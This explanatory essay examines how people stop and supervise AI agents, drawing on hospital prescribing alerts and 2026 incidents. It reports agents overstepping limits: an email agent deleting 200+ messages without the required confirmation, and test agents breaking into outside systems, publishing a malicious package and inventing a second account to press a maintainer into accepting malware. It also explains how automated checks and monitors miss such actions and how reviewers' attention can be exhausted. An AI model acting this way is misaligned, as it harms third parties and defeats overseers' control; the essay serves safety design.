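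A company that measures how often reviewers catch dangerous commands also needs to measure how often they block safe ones. Airports struggle to measure false alarms because screeners also reject bags for oversized bottles and for laptops left inside. Some TIP systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of bags, some of them harmless, so that any alarm on a harmless bag counts as a false alarm. A company could likewise plant safe commands that look alarming along with the dangerous ones.

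## Stopping an agent that is already running

Some harmful actions will get past reviewers however well a company tests them, and then somebody has to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, struggled to stop her agent even though she could see what it was doing.

### Two hundred deleted emails

Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her email and suggest what to delete or archive. She told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her instant messages ordering it to stop. Fortune (2026) quotes her post on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer and halted it there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy.

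Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says she believes that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction. An agent's model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. The summary apparently left out the instruction to confirm before acting. A short trial could not have revealed this problem, because it would not have reached the text limit.

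Her approval checkpoint was only a sentence in a conversation. A coding agent's permission prompts usually come from the harness, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. If the harness holds back every deletion until a person clicks "yes", the model can't delete anything without approval, even if the rule is no longer in its context.

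Compaction does not explain why the later messages failed. The agent may not have processed them until it had finished a batch of work, or it may have read them and carried on. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened. In either case, Yue was asking the agent to stop itself, whereas at the computer she could stop the program whether or not the model cooperated. A "stop" button of the kind the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems should also work without the model's cooperation, and it should work from a phone.

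### The arithmetic of a late stop

The damage an agent does before someone stops it is roughly

D = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where r is the rate of harmful actions, t₁ is the time until a responsible person notices, t₂ is the time that person takes to decide, and t₃ is the time the stop takes to work. Yue noticed and decided quickly, but her first method of stopping the agent never took effect.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one email per second. Monitoring software pages an engineer after one minute. The engineer responds ten minutes later, takes two minutes to decide, and uses a stop control that works in ten seconds. The agent will have deleted 790 emails, 600 of them between the page and the engineer's response. Drills that halved the decision time would save only 60 emails. A limit of 50 deletions would stop the agent after 50 seconds without anyone having to respond.

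| What stops the agent | Time since the first deletion | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 50 deletions | 50 seconds | 50 |
| Engineer who answers a page in ten minutes | 13 minutes 10 seconds | 790 |
| Developer who looks seven hours later | 7 hours | 25,200 |

To match the limit, a person would have to notice the problem, decide to act and stop the agent within 50 seconds. The controller at Jumperkine, on duty in front of the screen, took 42 seconds just to attempt a call. In Yue's case, a limit of 50 would have saved at least three-quarters of the emails.

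The limit would also halt an agent that is correctly deleting 5,000 old newsletters. If each approval released another 50 deletions, the user would have to approve about a hundred times, which would bring back the habit of clicking "yes". It would be better for the agent to ask once for the whole job, with a list of senders, or to move the messages to a folder from which the user can restore them. Moving messages reduces the harm per action, so a slow response matters less.

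A single action, such as publishing a password or wiping a database, can do all its harm before an on-call engineer can respond. Limiting the number of actions doesn't prevent this. The agent must either lack permission for such actions or wait for approval before taking them.

Many developers seem to want such limits. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them comfortable giving agents more autonomy, and 34% of responses mentioned adjustable supervision, security safeguards or protection of sensitive data. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

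### Do frequent interruptions mean better supervision?

An early 2026 Anthropic study, covered by The Decoder, found that people with about 750 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval roughly twice as often as beginners. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

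The rise could mean that experienced users have become better supervisors who step in when it matters. It could also happen because experienced users turn off approval prompts, which leaves interrupting the agent as their only way to intervene. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, because the agent already stops and asks.

A shift to fully automatic sessions could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted far more often in those sessions than in others. Suppose automatic sessions went from 20% to 40% of the total, all sessions had the same number of turns, and users interrupted at a fixed rate in each kind of session. To produce the rise from 5% to 9%, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. That gap seems too large, so something else probably contributed. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, and longer turns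 give them more chances to interrupt, so they could interrupt a larger share of turns even while interrupting less often per hour.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that people interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, with no clear change over time. They objected to the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. People therefore make most corrections after the agent has finished. This is sensible for code, which a developer can revise before anyone uses it, but it would not have restored a deleted inbox.

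Interruption rates have the same weakness as approval rates, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. An interruption to change the colour of a button counts the same as one that saves a database. If agents made a dangerous mistake in one turn out of a thousand, a person could interrupt 9% of turns and still miss all of those mistakes. Better evidence would be the share of harmful actions that users stop, and how much damage each one does before the user stops it.

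### Nobody at the keyboard

Other sessions have no supervisor to interrupt them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of proposed code changes. A manager at another company said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents "for hours on end". Anthropic published these success stories to promote auto mode, so they are weak evidence of how often unattended runs go wrong, but they do show that some users have stopped watching on purpose.

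Even a diligent person who watches four sessions in turn, for five minutes each, leaves every agent unwatched for 15 minutes at a time. Damage also grows with the number of agents. If 20 agents share a faulty instruction, a limit of 50 deletions each allows 1,000 in total, so a company also needs a shared limit.

The customers Vorwerck describes kept some fixed protections. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders, and two of the people interviewed don't let the agent message colleagues on its own. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, still approves each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. This combination makes sense because it saves a person's attention for work done while they are there.

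### Half awake at three in the morning

A company that runs agents overnight can put an engineer on call, but an engineer woken by a page may respond well before they can think clearly. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, is usually worst in the first few minutes and mostly fades within about half an hour, but it can last an hour or more, especially after too little sleep or a sudden awakening from deep sleep. Much of the research uses simple tests of reaction time or mental arithmetic, so it only roughly indicates how well someone would judge a complicated software failure.

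*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the time to acknowledgement separately from the time to competent control, and recording what the agent does in between. If an engineer acknowledges a page in five minutes and needs another 15 to 30 minutes to think clearly, competent control takes 20 to 35 minutes, but a company that records only acknowledgement times would report five. An agent deleting one email per second would delete 1,200 to 2,100 emails before the engineer had competent control.

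Sleep inertia is another reason for a stop-first rule like the one for train controllers. A groggy engineer can probably pause an agent more reliably than they can judge whether an alert is real, and the pause stops the harm while they wake up.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents they were testing had reached real outside systems. These incidents are the best-documented cases of experts having to notice and stop agents that were doing harm. They do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests measured how well AI models can hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

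OpenAI's on-call staff had an early chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a security tool alerted the company that agents were scanning its research network. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation, in which agents were using a shared software server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

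The tool raised the alarm, and the people who investigated found the unusual behaviour but judged that it could continue, so lost vigilance doesn't explain this failure. They may have lacked context that others in the company had. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled an incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of this.

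That incident began when the agents' activity overwhelmed the server. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stopping the run in June would therefore not have been enough unless OpenAI also kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing.

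For a company with many copies of an agent, t₃ can be days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's first alert, on 19 July, was about the agents' separate attack on its own network. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs soon afterwards and connected the two events on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using that family of models, but it found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

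AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff did not notice until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

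A maintainer of the software project had already refused the malicious code, even though the agent had invented several people to argue for it. This approval checkpoint worked. Unlike a developer who answers permission prompts, the maintainer was not using the agent or waiting for it to finish a task.

Anthropic discovered only by searching old records that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review 141,006 evaluation runs. On 23 and 24 July it identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found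 a fourth incident, from January.

| Incident | Who or what noticed | Delay before the operator noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | About 8 days | OpenAI began stopping runs soon after its alert and found the last version of the model on 29 July |
| AISI, from 25 July | General security monitoring | About 3 days | Staff ended all runs within an hour |
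| Anthropic, from April | Review of old records | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began |
| Anthropic, January | A later search of records | About 7 months | The run had long since ended |

In all of these cases, people took far longer to notice the problem than an on-call engineer would need to answer a page. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene if they had been alerted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Faster responses to alerts would not have helped with evaluations that nobody was monitoring.

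Stopping the agent may not stop all of the harm, either. One of Anthropic's agents uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. The agent then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to break into a security company's database. A prompt shutdown could have prevented that break-in, but it would not have removed the package, which other people could still have installed.

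### When nobody answers

An agent waits if no one responds to a permission prompt, but it usually carries on if no one responds to a page, so silence then counts as permission. An agent could also be designed to stop unless someone intervenes, as a train with a vigilance device does.

| If nobody answers, the agent | When the danger is real | When the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | The proposed action does not happen | Work stalls until someone returns |
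| Continues | Harm goes on for the whole delay | Nothing is lost |
| Stops | Harm ends soon after the alarm | The company may lose work or find it half finished |

OpenAI is moving from the second row towards the third. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully automatic shutdown as the eventual goal for severe problems.

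Meeting both 30-minute targets would still leave an agent running for up to an hour. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. At that pace the agents would take about 160 more actions in an hour, not all of them harmful. An hour is far better than eight days, but it is long enough for an agent to copy private data. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had already improved them with the incident in mind.

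Whether to stop an agent before a person responds to an alert depends on how often alerts are real and how slowly people respond. Suppose a share p of alerts are real, a real problem does harm h per minute, people take T minutes to respond, and a needless stop does harm C. Stopping first is better on average when p × h × T is greater than (1 − p) × C. If one alert in 20 is real and people take 30 minutes to respond, stopping first is better when a real problem does more harm per minute than about 0.6 needless stops. If they take ten minutes, the threshold rises to 1.9. The case for an automatic stop is therefore strongest at night, when people respond most slowly.

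Pausing an agent and saving its work lowers C, because someone can restart it in the morning. But stopping it halfway through a change to a live database could leave a service broken. For such jobs, the company has to decide in advance whether the agent should finish the step, reverse it, or leave everything as it is.

An agent also needs a way to stop itself. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. In another incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and ended the attack on its own, but when Anthropic reran parts of the session, the model usually carried on. A working abort option is easy to provide and worth having, but the company can't rely on an agent to use it.

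In its own hacking evaluations, Anthropic now uses an automated check that blocks an attempt to escape the test, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the harm does not continue while the alert waits for an answer. However, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which review an agent's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because they, like the agent, treated its repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. The checks that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. A limit of 50 deletions applies regardless of the agent's reasoning, but such limits stop only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated and chose to count.

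## Fewer and harder approvals: hospital alerts and new designs for agents

Fixed limits cannot cover everything, so companies still need people to judge some of what their agents do. Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may interrupt with an alert about an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor must change the order or override the alert. Hospitals have tried making alerts rarer and making them harder to dismiss, and researchers have measured some of the results.

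Hospital alerts reverse the roles, because the doctor proposes the action and the software displays a warning. But when a doctor overrides an alert by reflex, the action goes ahead without anyone having considered the danger, just as it does when a developer approves an agent's action by reflex.

### Why do doctors override alerts?

Doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to an earlier review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Many of those physicians still said they would act on the warning. In 33% of overrides, they said they would monitor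 the patient as recommended, and in 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended.

An override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as an approval rate. Still, 55% of physicians surveyed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations, overload (having too much information and too little time to sort it) and desensitisation, or habituation. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

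Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as other clinicians. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or about 0.62 per visit. If one more reminder per visit caused the acceptance rate to fall by 30%, the clinician would accept 13.6% of 4.2 reminders, or 0.57, slightly fewer than before. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

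The team found no sign of desensitisation, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. But this was only six reminders, and the team cites another study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Yearly visits are also a crude measure of workload and can't show whether a doctor ignores more alerts at the end of a long day.

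The finding about repeats is the most useful for coding agents. A second request to run the same tests on the same project gives the developer no new information, and a narrow saved rule can safely remove it.

### An alert that was hard to override

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried the opposite approach with one dangerous pair of drugs. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers built a "nearly hard stop" that blocked an order for the second drug unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

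According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new hard-stop alert or the existing procedure. The clinicians triggered 342 alerts. With the hard stop, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% under the existing procedure.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received one of the drugs late, though none were harmed. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

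The trial shows that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that inconvenience improves judgement. It counted every abandoned order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug. In signal detection terms, the hard stop may only have shifted the criterion, making doctors more willing to abandon good and bad orders alike. Four known delays among roughly a hundred abandoned orders might be acceptable if the hard stop prevented serious bleeding, but 342 alerts were too few to show how much it prevented.

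The university's hospitals later had a pharmacist call the doctor instead. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", for cases such as when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

Another hospital used three levels of alert, with the results that *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports:

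| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 97% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the differences between their results do not measure the effect of firmness alone. But the hospital interrupted its doctors about 100 times for each prescription that a reminder stopped, and reserved the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of alerts.

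### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

The physicians surveyed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* used software that raised about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, of two types. Prescribing did not change significantly when the researchers removed both types, so those alerts had apparently achieved little. The result doesn't show whether doctors then paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

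Comparisons between systems suggest that they might. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a study by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals with the same drug-interaction service. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings where the software sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% where it did not. The 100% rate may mean that the first hospital's software prevented clinicians from overriding those warnings, in which case the result is weaker evidence that sorting alerts improved their attention.

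Better evidence comes from a selective alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers, which appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 of these alerts. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% for patients who had not. Clinicians who overrode the alert were evidently considering the patient's history, whether or not they were right to rely on it.

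Making alerts rare does not guarantee that doctors will accept them. MedGuard, a machine-learning system, raised alerts on 2.28% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. Another system raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 43% of them.

Someone also has to choose which alerts to drop, and *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* notes that physicians disagree about this. It also describes a machine-learning model that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. Using such a model as a filter is risky because it learns from doctors' mistaken overrides as well as their sound ones. A company that trained a filter on developers' approvals would have the same problem, since Anthropic's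 testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

### Approving a plan or a finished batch

An agent can interrupt developers less by asking them to approve a whole task at once. It lists the steps it intends to take, and the developer approves or revises the list once instead of answering 40 prompts. Seeing the steps together with their purpose makes a strange one easier to notice. Users also engage with plans, rejecting 39% of them compared with 3% of individual requests, although rejection rates don't measure how many dangerous steps users catch.

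Two examples from Anthropic's incident log show what plan review can miss. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from the shared server as well. A plan with the line "clean up old branches" would have looked harmless. In the other, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and it began searching the computer for other credentials. No plan would have included that step, because the agent improvised it. Approving a plan is safe only if the software holds back actions outside the plan and the plan is specific enough to show which actions those are.

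Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This suits code because a developer can reject the changes before anyone uses them, but it doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

Under selective escalation, an agent takes reversible actions on its own and needs a person's approval for the rest. An engineer at Nuro built his own version before Anthropic released auto mode. As Vorwerck describes it, a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack.

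This should help a reviewer because dangers make up a larger share of the remaining requests. The reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2, treats a missed danger as about 18 times as bad as a false block, and therefore catches 16% of dangers. If software lets nine in ten requests through and overlooks one danger in six, the reviewer sees 20 requests a day, of which about one in 120 is dangerous. The best criterion then falls from 3 to about 1.94, and the reviewer catches 53% of the dangers they see, or 44% of all dangers.

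But the software has removed the requests that were easiest to recognise as safe, so the reviewer will probably find it harder to tell which of the rest are dangerous. If d′ falls to 1.5, the reviewer catches 26% of all dangers, and if it falls to 1, only 7%, which is worse than before. Whether selective escalation improves safety therefore depends partly on what the prompt shows. A prompt that shows which database a command will reach and whether a backup exists could keep d′ high.

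People may also disagree about which actions deserve a prompt. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Each labelled 125 actions by a coding agent. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people, and Turan deliberately chose many borderline actions. Still, a company should settle such disagreements in a written policy before anyone starts answering prompts.

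### A budget for the reviewer's attention

Turan also models attention as a supply that each request uses up. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, loses two percentage points with each further request, and catches only 20% of dangers from the 65th onwards.

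In the simulation, software gives each of the 125 actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was tired. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
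|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, showing the reviewer every action lets more dangerous ones through than showing them fewer. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the software escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 of them produce 44 reviews, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 then misses the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the software escalates only 26%, the same 50 actions produce 13 reviews, which is well within the reviewer's capacity. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer's accuracy starts to fall.

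Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and that only a study of real people could confirm them. The percentages also would not transfer to ordinary work, because Turan thought two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters more. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If a fresh reviewer does no better than that, saving their attention can't raise the catch rate above about 17%.

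The hospital records support the idea only in part. Ancker and colleagues found lower acceptance among clinicians who received more reminders per visit, but not among those with more visits. This pattern fits a limit on how many messages people will consider at once better than it fits a supply of attention that runs down. A company that adopts a budget must also decide what happens once the reviewer has used it up. Further risky actions should wait until the next day or fail, because if they went ahead unreviewed, an attacker could get a harmful action through just by using up the budget first.

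### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should treat the needs of the overseer as being as important as the agent's abilities. Their position paper collects about two dozen possible measures, including these three:

- **Planted errors.** The company inserts known mistakes into the agent's output. A reviewer who misses one takes a break, moves to other work or gets more training.
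- **Rotation.** People move between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- **Separation of roles.** The person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from its approval.

The best evidence is for planted errors, which identify weak screeners at airports and may modestly improve detection. Rotation is meant to give reviewers both rest and practice. The rest would probably do little for a developer who answers a prompt every few minutes, since breaks barely affected airport screeners. The practice, however, could preserve the expertise that a reviewer needs to recognise a bad command.

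A hospital system in which pharmacists screened alerts before doctors saw them gives some support to separate roles. According to *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists examined 1,554 critical alerts and raised 594 with the doctors, who accepted 71.2% of the proposed changes. This screening spared the doctors more than 60% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, and pharmacists bring expert knowledge as well as independence. With coding agents, a second person would often know less than the developer about what the agent was supposed to do, and having one review 200 prompts a day would be expensive. Separate roles therefore make most sense for a few serious actions.

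Reviewers could also write down what they expect before seeing the agent's proposal, such as which database it should touch, so that the proposal doesn't shape their view. Employers could track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing better.

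Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions, and because agents are improving too fast. Their argument is reasonable, but some of their evidence of mental decline comes from tasks unlike approving commands. One study they cite measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They also concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which could make developers reluctant to build them.

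### Sandboxes and their openings

A sandbox works no matter how inattentive its user is, but it needs upkeep. Anthropic says someone must configure each new capability and that giving the agent access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

AISI's hacking tests show how much an agent's network access matters. The agents ran inside virtual machines and did not try to break out, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they could contact real people. The lack of any network restriction surprised Willison (2026) more than anything else about the incident. AISI is now building finer network controls for these tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. Similarly, a coding agent may need to download software packages, but it rarely needs to publish them. Separate permissions for downloading and publishing would have stopped the malicious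 upload to PyPI.

### An automated reviewer in place of the person

Claude Code's auto mode uses another AI model to check actions that a sandbox or fixed rule doesn't settle. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip this check, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. The model checks almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent nor text planted on a web page can manipulate the check into a bad decision. The check has more than 20 rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a required review. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose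 to do on its own counts as unauthorised.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about the actions that the first flagged. Anthropic's tests in March 2026 show what each stage contributed:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
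|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. A person choosing a criterion faces the same trade-off, and Anthropic chose a fairly strict criterion for blocking to keep interruptions rare.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

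The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may miss more often.

Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with invented examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about the project. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

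Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but it must stop and involve the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Reviewing only blocked actions would be much easier than answering every prompt. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the March rates hold, a developer with 200 requests a day would see about one blocked action a day, and about one in six of those would be dangerous. The developer would have good reason to read each one, but would never see the dangerous actions that the check let through.

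Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This seems to conflict with its experiment, in which the automated check caught 89% of dangerous commands and testers caught far fewer. The advice can be right for an engineer who knows the system, has something to lose and reviews by hand only occasionally. For example, the Gusto engineer who approves each step on live infrastructure typically works in bursts of about 20 minutes. The advice would be poor for someone who changes production systems all day. In either case, the company could require a person's approval and also keep the automated check running.

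### How a student and a maintainer stopped an agent

A bystander raised the alarm about AISI's agent. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his résumé. On the code-sharing site GitHub, he noticed that a proposed change to a network-scanning program called myNetwork contained hidden malware, and he posted a warning.

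The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its claim and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The program's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

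Several conditions favoured this review. The code stayed out of the program until the maintainer accepted it, so taking time over the decision did almost no harm. Neither the maintainer nor Demir had asked for the change or needed it to finish their own work. They could examine the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. AISI says a member of the public also opened the suspect code in an isolated environment, which contained it. Demir also got a second opinion from a system that had no part in the argument.

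A developer answering permission prompts usually has none of these advantages. The maintainer also had only one suspicious change to judge. If agents sent 200 plausible changes a day, volunteers could not give each one the same scrutiny.

Luck also played a part. Reuters could not reach the program's creator, so nobody knows whether the creator would have refused without Demir's warning. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". We also cannot infer from one refusal how often such attacks fail, since a successful one might go unnoticed.

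### Better reviewers or fewer reviews?

Mitchell and colleagues' case for supporting the overseer is strongest where safety depends on what someone wants. The automated check's typical mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. Hard rules also require human judgement, because someone has to recognise the patient who does need both drugs. If companies stop asking people to review anything, fewer people will have the skill to set the rules or judge the exceptions. Poor approvals can also make agents worse, because companies may train agents on users' reactions. Agents trained on tired reviewers' reactions could learn to write plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

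Enforced limits don't depend on a reviewer staying alert. A credential that cannot delete customer data gives the same protection on the 200th request as on the first, at any hour. Nobody has to recognise a rare danger, which people did badly in the laboratory, at airports and in Anthropic's experiment. By contrast, most measures for supporting reviewers have had little or no testing with agents, and they take staff time every day. AISI similarly concludes from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model's own compliance with its boundaries.

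The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a company can describe in advance. Anthropic gives five examples from its incident log, and fixed limits could have stopped four of them. The company could require approval for any deletion on the shared server, store spare credentials where the agent can't access them, block uploads to public sites, and have the server reject any release that fails its checks. These limits would sometimes obstruct legitimate work, as the hard stop did in Philadelphia.

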